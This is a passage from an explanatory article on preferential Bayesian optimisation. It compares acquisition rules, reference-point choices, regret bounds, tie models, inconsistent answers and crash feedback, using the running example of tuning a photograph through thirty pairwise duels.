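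EUBO's closest competitor was batch expected improvement, or qEI, which scores a pair by how far its better option is expected to exceed the current best. The two rules performed similarly at first, but qEI later tended to stall. Astudillo and colleagues explain the stalling with an example in which the current best has a known utility of 0. There is a 25% chance that two other options are both better, one with a utility of 1 and the other with 0.5. Otherwise both are worse, one with a utility of −0.5 and the other with −1.

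qEI counts any shortfall below the current best as zero, so it scores a duel between the two uncertain options at 0.25 and a duel between one of them and the current best at only 0.19. It therefore keeps comparing the two uncertain options, which shows which of them is better but never whether either beats the current best. EUBO counts the shortfall in full, so it scores the same duels at −0.13 and 0.19 and chooses the one that includes the current best. This matters when the owner of a photograph has already edited it well, because the search then starts with a good version whose quality is fairly certain.

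Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six artificial functions with two to seven inputs. They started each run with the same number of duels per input, ran 100 more, and averaged the results over 20 repeats. When the simulated judge made few errors, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, random duels and LogEI on five of the six functions. It also beat nearly all the alternatives when the judge was less consistent.

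LogEI is the logarithm of expected improvement. Wu and Gardner took it from ordinary Bayesian optimisation without adapting it to duels, but it was still competitive with EUBO and the knowledge gradient. This is surprising given qEI's poor results, because taking a logarithm does not in principle change which pair scores highest. Perhaps the model rarely became certain enough about the current best for the flaw to matter.

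Both teams varied how often the judge made errors, setting the error rate at 10% to 30% for random pairs among the best 1% of settings. These settings have similar utilities, so a judge who errs on 30% of such pairs would be much more reliable on ordinary pairs. Astudillo and colleagues found that EUBO's lead was largest when errors were rare, as the theory predicts. In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025), a modified version of EUBO generally did better than the original when answers contained errors, but the original was as good or occasionally better when they didn't.

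EUBO also learns less about settings that are unlikely to be the best. In simulations with three artificial functions, *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compared it with a version of the paper's own method that does not allow for ties. The two had similar regret, but the models from EUBO's searches put 68% to 74% of settings in the right order, against 78% to 89% for the other method. This difference would matter to a researcher studying how the owner's liking varies across all settings, but not to an owner who wants only one good photograph.

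In all of these benchmarks, the simulated judges had fixed utilities and made random errors, much as the fitted models assume. They did not get tired, change their minds or remember earlier pictures. The benchmarks therefore show how well the rules work when the model is roughly right, but not when a person breaks its assumptions.

### A rule for thirty duels

The benchmarks also ran for much longer than the photograph search. With two sliders, four opening duels per input would use 8 of the owner's 30 questions and leave 22 for the acquisition function, compared with 100 or 150 in the benchmarks. Differences that appear late in a long search, such as qEI's tendency to stall, may not show up within 22 questions.

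The model's settings may matter as much as the rule. In simulations in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026), qEUBO's results depended strongly on whether the program was given settings such as the length scale or had to estimate them from the answers. The owner's program will have very few answers to estimate them from.

Waiting time should not be a serious obstacle. Astudillo and colleagues' program took 7 to 12 seconds on average to choose each EUBO duel, depending on the problem. In pilot studies that Lin and colleagues describe, data scientists and engineers at Meta took 8 to 13 seconds on average to answer a duel. Astudillo and colleagues suggest calculating the next duel for each possible answer while the person is deciding.

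EUBO is a reasonable default for the photograph. It has a simple formula, and BoTorch, a widely used Bayesian optimisation library, includes it. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) uses it as a starting point for designing advertisements, and *LILO* (2025) uses it as one for learning from written feedback. If the owner's answers are inconsistent and the program has a realistic estimate of the error size, the knowledge gradient is probably better, because it avoids duels whose answers could not change the recommendation. Dueling Thompson sampling is also practical with two sliders, and did well in González and colleagues' tests on two-input functions.

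## Choosing what to compare it with

Each candidate has to be compared with another option, and the choice of that option affects how much the program can learn from the person's answer. If the owner of the photograph has to choose between a well-lit version and a nearly black one, the program can predict the answer and learns almost nothing from it.

### Why a fixed reference point wears out

The simplest rule is to compare every candidate with the same picture, such as the unedited photograph. This works at first, when some candidates are better than the original and others are worse. Once the search has found a good region, nearly every candidate beats the original, so the answers no longer help distinguish the candidates.

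To see how quickly an answer loses its value, imagine an instrument that could read the difference between the owner's two impressions, error included, as a number. A duel reveals only whether that number is positive. With the probit link, the share of the instrument's information about the utility gap that a duel keeps is

φ(d)² / (Φ(d) × (1 − Φ(d))),

where φ and Φ are again the normal density and the cumulative normal curve, and d is the gap in noise units. One noise unit is √2σ, the standard deviation of the error in the difference. The numerator is the square of the rate at which the win rate changes with the gap, and the denominator is the variance of a single answer.

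| Gap in noise units | Better option wins | Information kept | Duels needed to match one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

Suppose the search has found two versions that are better than the original by 2.0 and 2.3 noise units. Estimating the 0.3 gap between them with a standard error of 0.15 takes about 70 duels if the owner compares them directly, but about 1,800 if the owner only compares each of them with the original. Comparing two pictures through a third would take four times as many duels even if all three were about equally good. The rest of the increase arises because the original loses almost every duel, so each answer gives little information about how much better the other version is.

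The logistic link has the same weakness. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, describe it with a constant, κ, which is 1 divided by the slope of the link function at the most lopsided possible pair. If utilities range from −5 to 5, κ is above 22,000, while the same calculation for two equal options gives 4. A duel between the best and the worst option therefore carries about 1/5,500 as much information as a duel between equals.

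A search with a fixed reference can still have a mathematical guarantee. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) proves that the average regret per question shrinks towards zero when the reference is fixed, but in this case it measures regret by the win rate against the reference. On the logistic scale, a version that is better than the reference by 3 beats it 95% of the time, and one that is better by 5 beats it 99% of the time. Their win rates differ by only 4 percentage points, although the second version would win 88% of direct duels against the first.

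### The current best, or the last candidate

If the reference is the best version found so far, it improves as the search proceeds, and most duels stay fairly close. The program also repeatedly tests the version it would recommend. A version that became the current best through one lucky answer will probably lose that position soon, because it appears in every duel. It may last longer if the owner's good first impression of it carries over into later duels.

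Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use the last candidate as the reference, whether it won or lost. Their algorithm, POP-BO, works as follows:

1. Choose a starting setting, and a limit on how large and how uneven the utility function may be.
2. Take the last candidate as the reference point. In the first duel, this is the starting setting.
3. Among all the functions that fit the answers so far, find the one that gives some setting the largest advantage over the reference. That setting is the new candidate.
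4. Ask the person which of the two is better.
5. Find the function that makes all the answers most probable, and keep every function that makes them nearly as probable. Return to step 2.

In the experiments, the threshold for "nearly as probable" loosened as more answers came in. After 25 answers, POP-BO kept any function under which those answers were at least 0.7% as probable as under the best-fitting function. Because of this wide margin and the optimism of step 3, the search tries settings that could still turn out to be very good.

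Each duel adds only one new setting, so 30 duels involve 31 settings instead of up to 60, which reduces the computation. POP-BO took about a tenth as long to run as dueling Thompson sampling.

The drawback is that a bad candidate becomes the next reference. Suppose the owner rejects a dark version that is 2 noise units worse than the current best, and the next candidate is 0.2 units better than the current best. Comparing this candidate with the dark version keeps only 9% of the information about the gap between them, while comparing it with the current best would keep 63%. The problem fades as the search converges, because consecutive candidates are then both good.

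Xu and colleagues tested POP-BO on seven artificial functions with two inputs and stopped each search after 30 duels, which made it the same size as the search for the photograph. Averaged over 30 runs, POP-BO's final choice was closer to the maximum than those of EUBO, dueling Thompson sampling and Takeno and colleagues' method on six of the seven functions. On three functions, it was still below the maximum by more than one standard deviation of the function's values.

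These results may overstate POP-BO's performance. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* points out that POP-BO needs direct scores to set some of its parameters, and nobody has such scores for a real photograph.

Xu and colleagues also used POP-BO to tune the air temperature and air speed in a building for comfort. They simulated an occupant's choices by calculating utilities with the Predicted Mean Vote, a standard formula for thermal comfort, and using the logistic link to turn them into random wins and losses. Over 30 runs, EUBO's final choice was slightly better than POP-BO's, but its cumulative regret was almost twice as high. That could be a reason to choose POP-BO in a real office, where people would have to sit through every setting. But the simulation assumed that the occupant remembered the last setting perfectly, and Xu and colleagues note that standard comfort models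 ignore differences between people.

### Choosing both options together

Pásztor and colleagues' method, MaxMinLCB, chooses a *leader* and a *follower* to compare. It first removes every setting that some other setting almost certainly beats. For each remaining setting, it calculates the lowest plausible win rate against each possible opponent. The leader is the setting whose smallest rate across opponents is highest, and the follower is the opponent against which the leader has that rate.

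For example, suppose the model predicts that version A beats B 60% of the time, give or take 15 percentage points. It predicts that A beats C 65% of the time and that B beats C 55% of the time, each give or take 35 points. The lowest plausible win rates are then:

| Leader | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 25% | – | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 10% | – | 0% |

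The program therefore shows A, the safest choice, against C, the version most likely to turn out much better than A. As the error bars shrink, the leader's worst figure rises towards 50%, and both options move towards the best setting.

Pásztor and colleagues compared several rules for choosing duels, using the same model and error bars for each. The table shows the cumulative regret of four of these rules after 2,000 duels with a simulated judge, averaged over 20 runs. Seven of the eight test problems are artificial functions. In the eighth, the program looks for restaurants that suit a user of the review site Yelp, with the user's ratings as utilities.

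| Problem | Leader and follower | Last candidate | Current best | Random plausible option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 | 89 | 163 | 101 |
| Matyas | 125 | 106 | 128 | 106 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 | 25 | 58 | 58 |
| Ackley | 56 | 65 | 111 | 84 |
| Eggholder | 113 | 134 | 141 | 213 |
| Hoelder | 141 | 136 | 132 | 200 |
| Michalewicz | 138 | 155 | 188 | 269 |
| Yelp | 175 | 199 | 255 | 214 |

Comparing each new candidate with the previous one, as POP-BO does, gave lower regret than MaxMinLCB on four of the eight problems, although Pásztor and colleagues write that MaxMinLCB "consistently outperforms" the other rules. Many of the differences could be due to chance. MaxMinLCB was clearly better on Ackley and Eggholder, which have many local peaks, and POP-BO's rule was better on the smooth Matyas function.

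Comparing each new candidate with the current best did worse than comparing it with the last candidate on seven problems. However, the rule that used the current best also chose its candidates differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reference point. Regret over 2,000 duels is also a poor guide to how good the final choice will be after 30.

Lazzaro and colleagues' program draws a separate random function from the model for each of the two options and chooses the function's highest point. Dueling Thompson sampling draws only one function, for the first option, and picks the opponent by its uncertainty.

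Lazzaro and colleagues model the difference in utility between two settings, so to score a single candidate, the program needs a second setting to compare it with, called an *anchor*. They prove that the choice of anchor doesn't change which candidate scores highest. Every function they draw can be written as f̃(x) − f̃(anchor), and the second term is the same for every candidate x, so changing the anchor raises or lowers all the scores equally. If a drawn function gives A, B and C utilities of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9, A scores highest whichever of them is the anchor.

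This is not true of rules that add a bonus for uncertainty, because the uncertainty of a gap depends on both settings. Suppose A has an expected utility of 0.6 and C has 0.4, and the program adds to each a bonus of one standard deviation of its gap from the anchor. If the anchor is close to A, the bonus might be 0.2 for A and 1.0 for C, so C wins by 1.4 to 0.8. If the anchor is close to C, the bonuses are reversed, and A wins by 1.6 to 0.6. The choice of anchor therefore partly determines which candidate the person sees.

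Astudillo and colleagues had already drawn two functions in a similar rule that they tested against EUBO. Lazzaro and colleagues' main contribution is a proof of how quickly regret falls. The proof requires their draws to vary more than the model's error bars suggest.

The newest method, GINOP, scores both options in a single step. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose the pair with the highest value of

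estimated utility of x + estimated utility of x′ + ω(x, x′),

where ω is the largest disagreement about the gap between x and x′ among all functions that fit the answers. Two identical pictures have an ω of zero, so the rule discourages duels between near copies.

In the earlier example, the current best has an expected utility of 1.0, candidate A has 0.9 and candidate B has 0.5. The gap between the candidate's utility and the current best's has a standard deviation of 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B. If plausible gaps extend one standard deviation either side of the mean, ω is 0.4 for A and 2.4 for B. The duel with A scores 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3 and the duel with B scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.9, so GINOP chooses B, as EUBO does.

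### What the regret bounds mean

A regret bound limits how fast the total regret can grow with the number of duels, T. The bounds below hold with high probability if the answers follow the logistic link and the utility function is as smooth as the kernel implies. They count the shortfall of both options in each duel. Γ(T), the maximum information gain, measures how much could be learned about the utility function from T well-chosen duels. The expressions leave out constants and logarithms.

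| Method | Total regret grows at most like | Duels needed to halve the average regret, smooth kernel |
|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (Γ(T) × T)^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| MaxMinLCB | κ² × Γ(T) × √T | 4 times as many |
| Two random draws | Γ(T) × √T, times a factor that depends on κ | 4 times as many |
| Kayal and colleagues' rounds | √(Γ(T) × T) | 4 times as many |
| GINOP | Γ(T) × √T + κ × Γ(T)³ | 4 times as many |

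In every case in the last column, total regret grows more slowly than the number of duels, so the average shortfall of the pictures on screen approaches zero. POP-BO has the slowest guaranteed convergence, though the method itself may not be slower than the others, because a bound can be loose. However, Xu and colleagues' simulations showed total regret growing at close to the three-quarter power of the number of duels.

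For the squared-exponential kernel used with the photograph, Γ(T) grows so slowly that it hardly matters. It grows much faster for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, especially with many inputs. With 12 sliders, as in Koyama and colleagues' photo tool, and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5, Γ(T) × √T grows like T to the power of 1.2. Regret can never grow faster than T, so the bounds for MaxMinLCB and the two draws guarantee nothing in this case. Kayal and colleagues' bound grows like T to the power of 0.85, which still guarantees that the average regret shrinks towards zero, but halving it could take about 110 times as many duels.

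Kayal and colleagues get this better bound by working in rounds. Within each round, their algorithm, MR-LPF, considers only the settings that could still be the best and repeatedly chooses the pair whose gap is most uncertain. This uncertainty depends on which pairs the person has already compared, but not on the answers, so the program could list every duel before the round begins. At the end of the round, the algorithm fits the model and removes every setting that some other setting almost certainly beats.

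MR-LPF chooses its pairs without looking at the answers, which simplifies the statistics and allows narrower error bars. An ordinary adaptive search needs wider ones because a lucky win changes which duels come next. The removals also leave settings that are close in quality, so their duels are informative. This lets the proof replace κ with 6 after the first round, but only if the search is long enough. A value of 6 corresponds to a pair in which the better option wins 79% of the time.

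For the photograph, MR-LPF's formula would divide 30 duels into rounds of 6, 14 and 10. The program fits each round's model only to that round's answers, so the last decision would ignore the first 20 answers, which is a lot of data to give up for a better long-run guarantee.

GINOP also removes κ from the main term, but without using rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues explain that as a search approaches the best setting, the two options being compared have nearly the same utility, which is where the link function is steepest. Duels between options with very different utilities happen mostly at the beginning and add only the second term in the table. When utility is a weighted sum of the inputs, GINOP's bound grows as slowly as any method's can.

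Kayal and colleagues conclude that finding a nearly optimal setting takes a number of preferences "of the same order" as the number of scores an ordinary search would need. This describes how the numbers grow, and the actual numbers can still differ by a large factor. Lazzaro and colleagues compared preference methods with an ordinary search that received noisy scores, and the ordinary search had much lower regret after the same number of trials. Their second test problem was to find which of 63 recorded mixtures of silver, gold and zinc produces the most hydrogen. On that problem, preferences were the better choice for a fixed budget only if a score cost sufficiently more than a comparison.

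The experiments do not settle which method is best, since each team found its own to be the best or close to it. Kayal and colleagues found that MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on every problem, including the Ackley function. Lazzaro and colleagues found that MaxMinLCB did better than MR-LPF on the same function. After 300 duels, their own method had about the same cumulative regret as MaxMinLCB and much less than MR-LPF. In Ben Yahmed and colleagues' tests over 2,000 duels, GINOP did best, with MR-LPF close behind. With only 30 duels, the bounds don't help in choosing a method, because the constants they leave out could outweigh everything else.

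### When each new option costs money

A computer can show another version of the photograph for nothing. A cook who is looking for the best recipe has to make every dish, and the person tasting has to eat it. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* separates the cost of producing an option from the cost of judging a pair, and compares three ways of using EUBO:

- Two new options in each round, which costs two productions and one judgement.
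- One new option against the last one, which costs one production and one judgement.
- One new option against five earlier ones, which costs one production and five judgements.

Suppose the budget is 100 units and each judgement uses 1. If producing an option also uses 1 unit, the budget allows 33 rounds comparing two new options, 50 comparing one new option with the previous one, or 16 comparing one new option with five earlier ones. If producing an option uses 10 units, the budget allows only 4, 9 or 6 rounds, respectively. Comparing each new option with five earlier ones then gives 30 judgements, compared with 4 for the first method and 9 for the second.

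The paper simulated all three on the Branin function, which has two inputs. When judging was the main cost, comparing two new options each round worked best, although comparing each new option with the last was only slightly worse. When production and judging cost about the same, comparing each new option with the last was consistently best. When production was the main cost, comparing each new option with five earlier ones was best, and comparing two new options each round was clearly worst. With a fixed budget, the advantage of reusing the last option over making two new ones grew roughly in proportion to the ratio of production cost to judging cost.

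A new option can be compared with earlier ones only if they still exist. Food goes cold or has to be frozen and thawed, which the paper treats as a third cost. If storage is impossible, the most recent option may be the only one available. The paper's own method was designed for this situation.

### Memory, familiarity and links between duels

Reusing the last option saves money, but the person may have to judge it from memory. Suppose the error in a fresh impression has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a remembered one has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the difference then rises from 2 to 5, and an option that is better by 1 wins 67% of the time instead of 76%. For small gaps, reaching the same precision takes about two and a half times as many answers. If memory is that poor, producing the old option again may be cheaper.

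People may also favour an option because they have seen it before. Suppose familiarity adds half a noise unit to the reference, so that it wins 69% of duels against equally good newcomers. The effect on the search depends on how the program chooses the reference:

- With a fixed reference, every candidate looks worse by the same amount. The candidates stay in the right order relative to one another, and only the reference is overrated.
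- With the current best, a newcomer has to be better by more than half a noise unit before it wins most of its duels. The search may therefore stick with a slightly inferior version.
- With the last candidate, the bias adds up. Each new option looks half a unit worse than it should relative to the one before, so after ten duels the latest could seem five units too low relative to the first. The kernel corrects some of this if the search returns to settings close to the early ones.
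- With two new options, neither is familiar.

Lazzaro and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method treats both sides of a comparison alike, which they say is sometimes necessary with human and language-model judges. Their simulated judges did not favour either side, so their results do not show how much this matters.

A preference for whichever option is on the left is easier to deal with, because the program can swap the sides at random and turn the bias into extra noise. It can't do this when someone experiences the options one after the other and the reference always comes first. In that case, an occasional duel in the opposite order would help to separate a preference for the first option from a real difference in quality.

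The duels also have to place all the options on one scale. Thirty duels between new pairs give 30 separate results, such as "A beats B" and "C beats D", and none of them shows whether A is better than C. With two sliders, many of the 60 settings lie close together, so the kernel can link the pairs. With 12 sliders, the settings may be too far apart for the kernel to do this. A shared reference links all the options directly. POP-BO's chain also links them, but errors add up along the chain. The estimated difference between two options ten duels apart therefore has a standard error about 2.2 times as large as it would if they shared a reference.

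For the photograph, new versions take no effort to make and two fit on the screen together, so the program can let EUBO choose both options and then randomise which side each appears on. If several duels in a row involve only new versions from different parts of the square, it is worth bringing back the current best as the reference for the next duel.

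## Ties, contradictory answers and failed trials

After a few rounds the candidates begin to look alike, and sometimes the owner of the photograph sees no difference between the two versions. If the only buttons are "left" and "right", the owner has to guess, and the program records the guess as a real preference.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, point out that undecided people may favour one position when they guess, such as the first or the left. Their answers then mix what they perceived with how they guess. If they chose each position with equal probability, guessing would only add noise.

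A guess can also follow a visible difference unrelated to the question. *Perceived Duration Increases with Contrast, but Only a Little* considers this problem in an experiment on how long images seem to last. If unsure participants picked the image with the higher contrast, contrast would appear to increase perceived duration. Similarly, an undecided owner might click on the brighter photograph, and the program would learn a preference for brightness. Swapping the two sides would not help, because the owner would still pick the brighter photograph.

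### "Equal" and "I don't know"

A third button lets people avoid guessing, but it can mean either "equally good" or "I don't know". The first answer is evidence that the gap in utility is small. The second means that the person has no usable judgement, perhaps because they looked away or have forgotten the first option, and the gap may still be large.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which mice could walk to almond milk or apple juice. The mice chose each about equally often, although earlier tests had shown that they strongly preferred almond milk. They also hardly drank anything, so the even split probably meant the test had failed to measure their preference.

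Ou and colleagues tested a pair interface with a single button for ties. For the photograph, two buttons would be better, one for "equally good" and one for "skip". The program can use "equally good" answers as data and, after a "skip", either show the pair again later or drop it.

### A model with three answers

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, by Aras Erarslan and colleagues, adds ties to Thurstone's model. The person still forms two noisy impressions, but names a winner only if the impressions differ by more than a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference. If Δ is the utility of x minus the utility of x′, the probabilities are

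P(x is better) = Φ( (Δ − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(x′ is better) = Φ( (−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(tie) = 1 − P(x is better) − P(x′ is better).

With γ = 0, ties disappear and the ordinary probit link remains.

Suppose one photograph is better than another by 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the comparison noise √2σ is 1. The better photograph wins with probability Φ(−0.3), or 38%, and loses with probability Φ(−0.7), or 24%. The remaining 38% of comparisons are ties.

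Now suppose there is no tie button and the owner clicks "left" whenever they are undecided. The better version wins 76% of its duels when shown on the left and 38% when shown on the right. A program that does not model ties would estimate a gap of 0.7 from the left-hand duels and −0.3 from the right-hand ones.

A tie can be more informative than a win. In the earlier example, the warm version's win over the neutral one reduced the standard deviation of the utility gap from 1 to 0.83. With a tie threshold of 0.5, a tie would have reduced it to 0.72, because it makes large gaps in either direction unlikely. For two equally good options, answers with a tie button give 80% of the information that an exact reading of the person's impressions would. If the person instead tosses a coin when undecided, the figure falls to 50%, so the same precision takes about 1.6 times as many duels.

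Dewancker and colleagues had already added ties to the Bradley–Terry model. In *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020) extended the logistic approach to choices among several options. They warned that A can tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. For example, if options tie when they differ by less than 0.5, and A is better than B by 0.4 and B is better than C by 0.4, then A and C differ by 0.8 and do not tie. The program therefore should not merge tied versions into one.

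### Does allowing ties improve the search?

Erarslan and colleagues combined their tie model with an acquisition function that picks the candidate whose comparison should reveal most about the highest utility any setting can reach. Their method always compares the new candidate with the last one, which saves production costs. The model can already predict the winner when one candidate is much better, and a tie when the two are nearly equal, so the most informative candidates differ from the last one in utility by roughly the tie threshold.

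They tested the method on seven artificial functions with two inputs and ran each 30-round search 30 times. The table shows the average regret of the final choice on the Branin function, whose values they scaled from 0 to 1.

| Share of random pairs that tie | Tie method | Same method without ties | EUBO | POP-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 21% | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
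| 30% | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| 43% | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

In the paper's main comparison, which had 21% ties, the tie method had the lowest average regret on all seven functions, and the differences were statistically significant on six. The other methods could not accept ties, so the simulated judge gave them a random winner instead. The tie method did no better than POP-BO on Branin when there were no ties, so its advantage comes from using ties.

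Without ties, EUBO had the lowest regret. Erarslan and colleagues write that modelling ties becomes critical once about one random pair in ten is a tie, but at 15% EUBO was still slightly ahead on Branin and on one other function. It did this even though they had restricted it to comparing each candidate with the previous one, instead of letting it choose both options.

Adding ties to the model may not be enough if the acquisition function ignores them. The researchers gave the same tie model to two simpler rules. One chooses the setting with the highest expected utility plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the other chooses the setting with the largest expected lead over the last candidate plus a similar bonus. Their regrets on Branin were 0.047 and 0.039, both worse than EUBO's 0.034 with random winners. But the researchers did not combine EUBO with the tie model, which would be the simplest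 change to the photograph program.

### A trial with a food extruder

Erarslan and colleagues also tried the method on a machine that turns a mixture of pea and hemp protein into a fibrous meat substitute. Three operators, ranging from a relative novice to an expert, each searched for the best temperature, screw speed and water feed. Each sample took 5 to 10 minutes to produce, and the operators had to judge it while it was still warm. They answered "the same" both when they could not tell two samples apart and when they found them equally good.

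Each operator completed 30 rounds. The first 15 used samples that another person had made in advance, with settings spread over the whole range. The acquisition function selected the settings for 13 of the remaining rounds, and the other two used the settings that the model predicted to be best at that point. Each operator reported two to four ties.

All three operators were satisfied with the final product. Each then made one to four attempts to find something better by hand, and none preferred what they found. This shows that people can use the method on a real machine within about a working day. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the method beats an operator working alone or any other search. Even if the method satisfied only half of all operators, all three would be satisfied one time in eight. The trial also doesn't show that the tie answer helped. Ties made up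 only about 7% to 14% of the answers, and in the simulations EUBO did about as well when ties were that rare.

### When answers contradict each other

The noise term σ covers random variation in a person's answers to the same duel, which averages out over further duels. More data does not remove errors that all point in the same direction, or help when no utility function can represent the person's preferences.

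| Cause | Does the noise term cover it? | Sign in the answers | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Yes | Repeated duels disagree, mostly for similar versions | Repeat a few duels to estimate σ |
| Fatigue | Partly | Repeats agree less often late in the session | Take a break, or use a larger σ for late answers |
| Favouring one side | Only if sides are random | One side wins far more than half the duels | Swap sides at random |
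| Circular preferences | No | The same circle returns when the duels are repeated | Ask which feature should decide |
| Changed taste | No | Late answers reverse clear early ones | Discount or discard old answers |

Fatigue violates the assumption that all answers are equally noisy. If σ doubles during the session, a photograph that used to win 76% of its comparisons with a slightly worse one wins only 64%. For close pairs, a late answer carries about a quarter as much information as an early one, but a model with a single σ gives both the same weight.

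If sides are assigned at random, the version on the left should win about 15 of 30 duels, give or take three, so 21 wins would be suspicious. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend allowing a third answer and analysing each order of presentation separately. But a third answer may not remove the bias. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted two models to 19 sets of biased answers. The model in which people need less evidence for one answer fitted 18 of them better than the model in which people guess when undecided. A trial with a tie button therefore still needs random sides. In the extruder trial the new sample always came second, so a preference for the later sample would have looked like a preference for the new settings.

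**Circular preferences.** The psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1969 how someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without making a mistake. People may ignore a small difference in one feature until several small differences add up. Suppose A has a more dramatic sky than B but slightly less natural skin tones, and B differs from C in the same way. The owner overlooks the skin tones in both duels and picks the more dramatic sky. Between A and C, the difference in skin tones is too large to overlook, so C wins. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes how circular preferences can also arise when people choose whichever option is better on more features.

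Because a PBO model cannot represent a real circle, it would give the three photographs similar utilities and treat the answers as noise.

Pfefferle and colleagues report that truly circular preferences are relatively rare in data from people and animals. Random error can easily be mistaken for them. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on an earlier study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the study's index of circularity was not based on any model of how people choose. They reclassified the participants using two models that allow people with consistent preferences to vary their answers.

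Pfefferle and colleagues propose an "intransitivity ratio" to check the quality of a ranking. It works when people have compared every pair of options, but a PBO search may never compare any three photographs with one another. The owner could repeat a suspicious set of three duels ten times each, but that would use up all 30 questions. Even if C then beat A in eight of the ten, two equally good versions would produce that result 5% of the time. It is more practical to ask the owner whether sky or skin matters more.

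The program can check for a change of taste by repeating some early duels that had a clear winner. If the model gives the winner a 92% chance each time, random error will make a repeated answer differ from the first about 15% of the time. If three out of three answers reverse, the owner's taste has probably changed, because this would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

*ODIN* (2025), which describes a system that learns how a user wants questions translated into database queries, lists two common remedies. A sliding window keeps only the most recent answers, and a decay function gradually reduces the weight of older ones. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) uses a sliding window in ordinary Bayesian optimisation to keep up with equipment whose best settings change over time.

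Both remedies reduce the amount of usable data. If each answer loses 5% of its weight with every new duel, 30 answers count for about as much as 16 at full weight. If the owner's taste has not changed, the program would lose almost half the information, so it should not discount answers without evidence of a change.

The model will also take time to catch up when a user's preferences change. *PREFER* (2026), which describes a system for writing personalised summaries of reviews, simulated a user whose interest shifted gradually from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimates lagged behind the shift. A version that selected its material partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, perhaps because the latter kept showing what the user used to like.

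Gradual discounting is too slow if the owner suddenly wants the picture to look like evening. A button labelled "I want something different now" would let the program discard the old preferences at once. The program could keep its estimate of σ, since a change of aim does not necessarily make the owner less consistent.

### Trials that crash

Some trials fail before anyone can judge the result. In the extruder trial, operators stopped a run if they expected the machine to block, and marked the new settings as worse than the previous ones. This records a failed run as an ordinary loss. If the previous settings were also poor, the model learns only that the new ones are even worse, and may suggest similar settings again.

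Menn and colleagues propose a stronger signal in their 2026 paper on crash feedback. Their method, CrashPBO, keeps one list of crashed trials and one of successful trials, and adds artificial answers to the data:

1. If a trial crashes, the program adds a loss against every successful trial so far.
2. If a trial succeeds, the program adds a win against every crashed trial so far.
3. If both trials in a duel succeed, the program also adds the person's actual choice.

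After 12 successes and 3 crashes, the data contain 36 artificial answers. These answers lower the estimated utility around each crash, so the acquisition function tends to avoid those areas. The method doesn't need a separate model of where crashes occur and works with any acquisition function, but at least one trial in the first duel must succeed.

The artificial answers can outnumber the real ones, and the model treats each as separate evidence even though many come from the same crash. The kernel also lowers the estimates for good settings near the one that crashed. The method could therefore steer the search away from the best setting if that setting is right next to a dangerous one.

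Menn and colleagues tested CrashPBO with EUBO on artificial functions with one to eight inputs, where about half of all settings counted as crashes. The table shows the average share of trials that crashed.

| What the candidate is compared with | EUBO alone | With crash feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far | 30% | 11% |
| Last option | 34% | 17% |
| Another new option | 18% | 12% |

The paper's headline figure, a 63% reduction in crashes, comes from the first row. Ordinary EUBO crashed much less often when it chose two new options, and the best version of CrashPBO reduced crashes by about 39% relative to that. The final settings were slightly better in all three cases, but the improvement was much smaller than the variation between tests.

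The researchers then used the method on three robots. Three members of their laboratory each tuned a small drone's backflip in 15 trials, two or three of which ended in a crash. One person ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. A typical crashed trial took 75 seconds and a successful one 25, so avoiding crashes saves time as well as wear. The researchers did not compare the method with ordinary PBO in this experiment.

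The second robot had to swing a pendulum upright. Over two sets of 20 trials, it failed 10 times with CrashPBO, 16 times with EUBO and 21 times with random settings. The difference between CrashPBO and EUBO could easily be due to chance, because each method had only one run per set.

A person can also report a "crash" when a trial works but they strongly dislike it. When someone steered the third robot, a self-balancing unicycle, up a ramp, they reported three crashes, all for settings that made it turn too slowly. The driver could also repeat the best settings to refresh their memory, so only 15 of the 20 runs in each task led to a decision. The method does not accept "cannot decide" as an answer, which Menn and colleagues leave to future work.

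For the photograph, a "reject" button would serve the same purpose. When the owner rejects a nearly black version, the program ranks it below every version they have not rejected, which avoids duels that would only confirm how bad it is. The owner should use the button only for versions they would never want, because one hasty click adds many artificial answers.

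## Many parameters, several outcomes and longer lists

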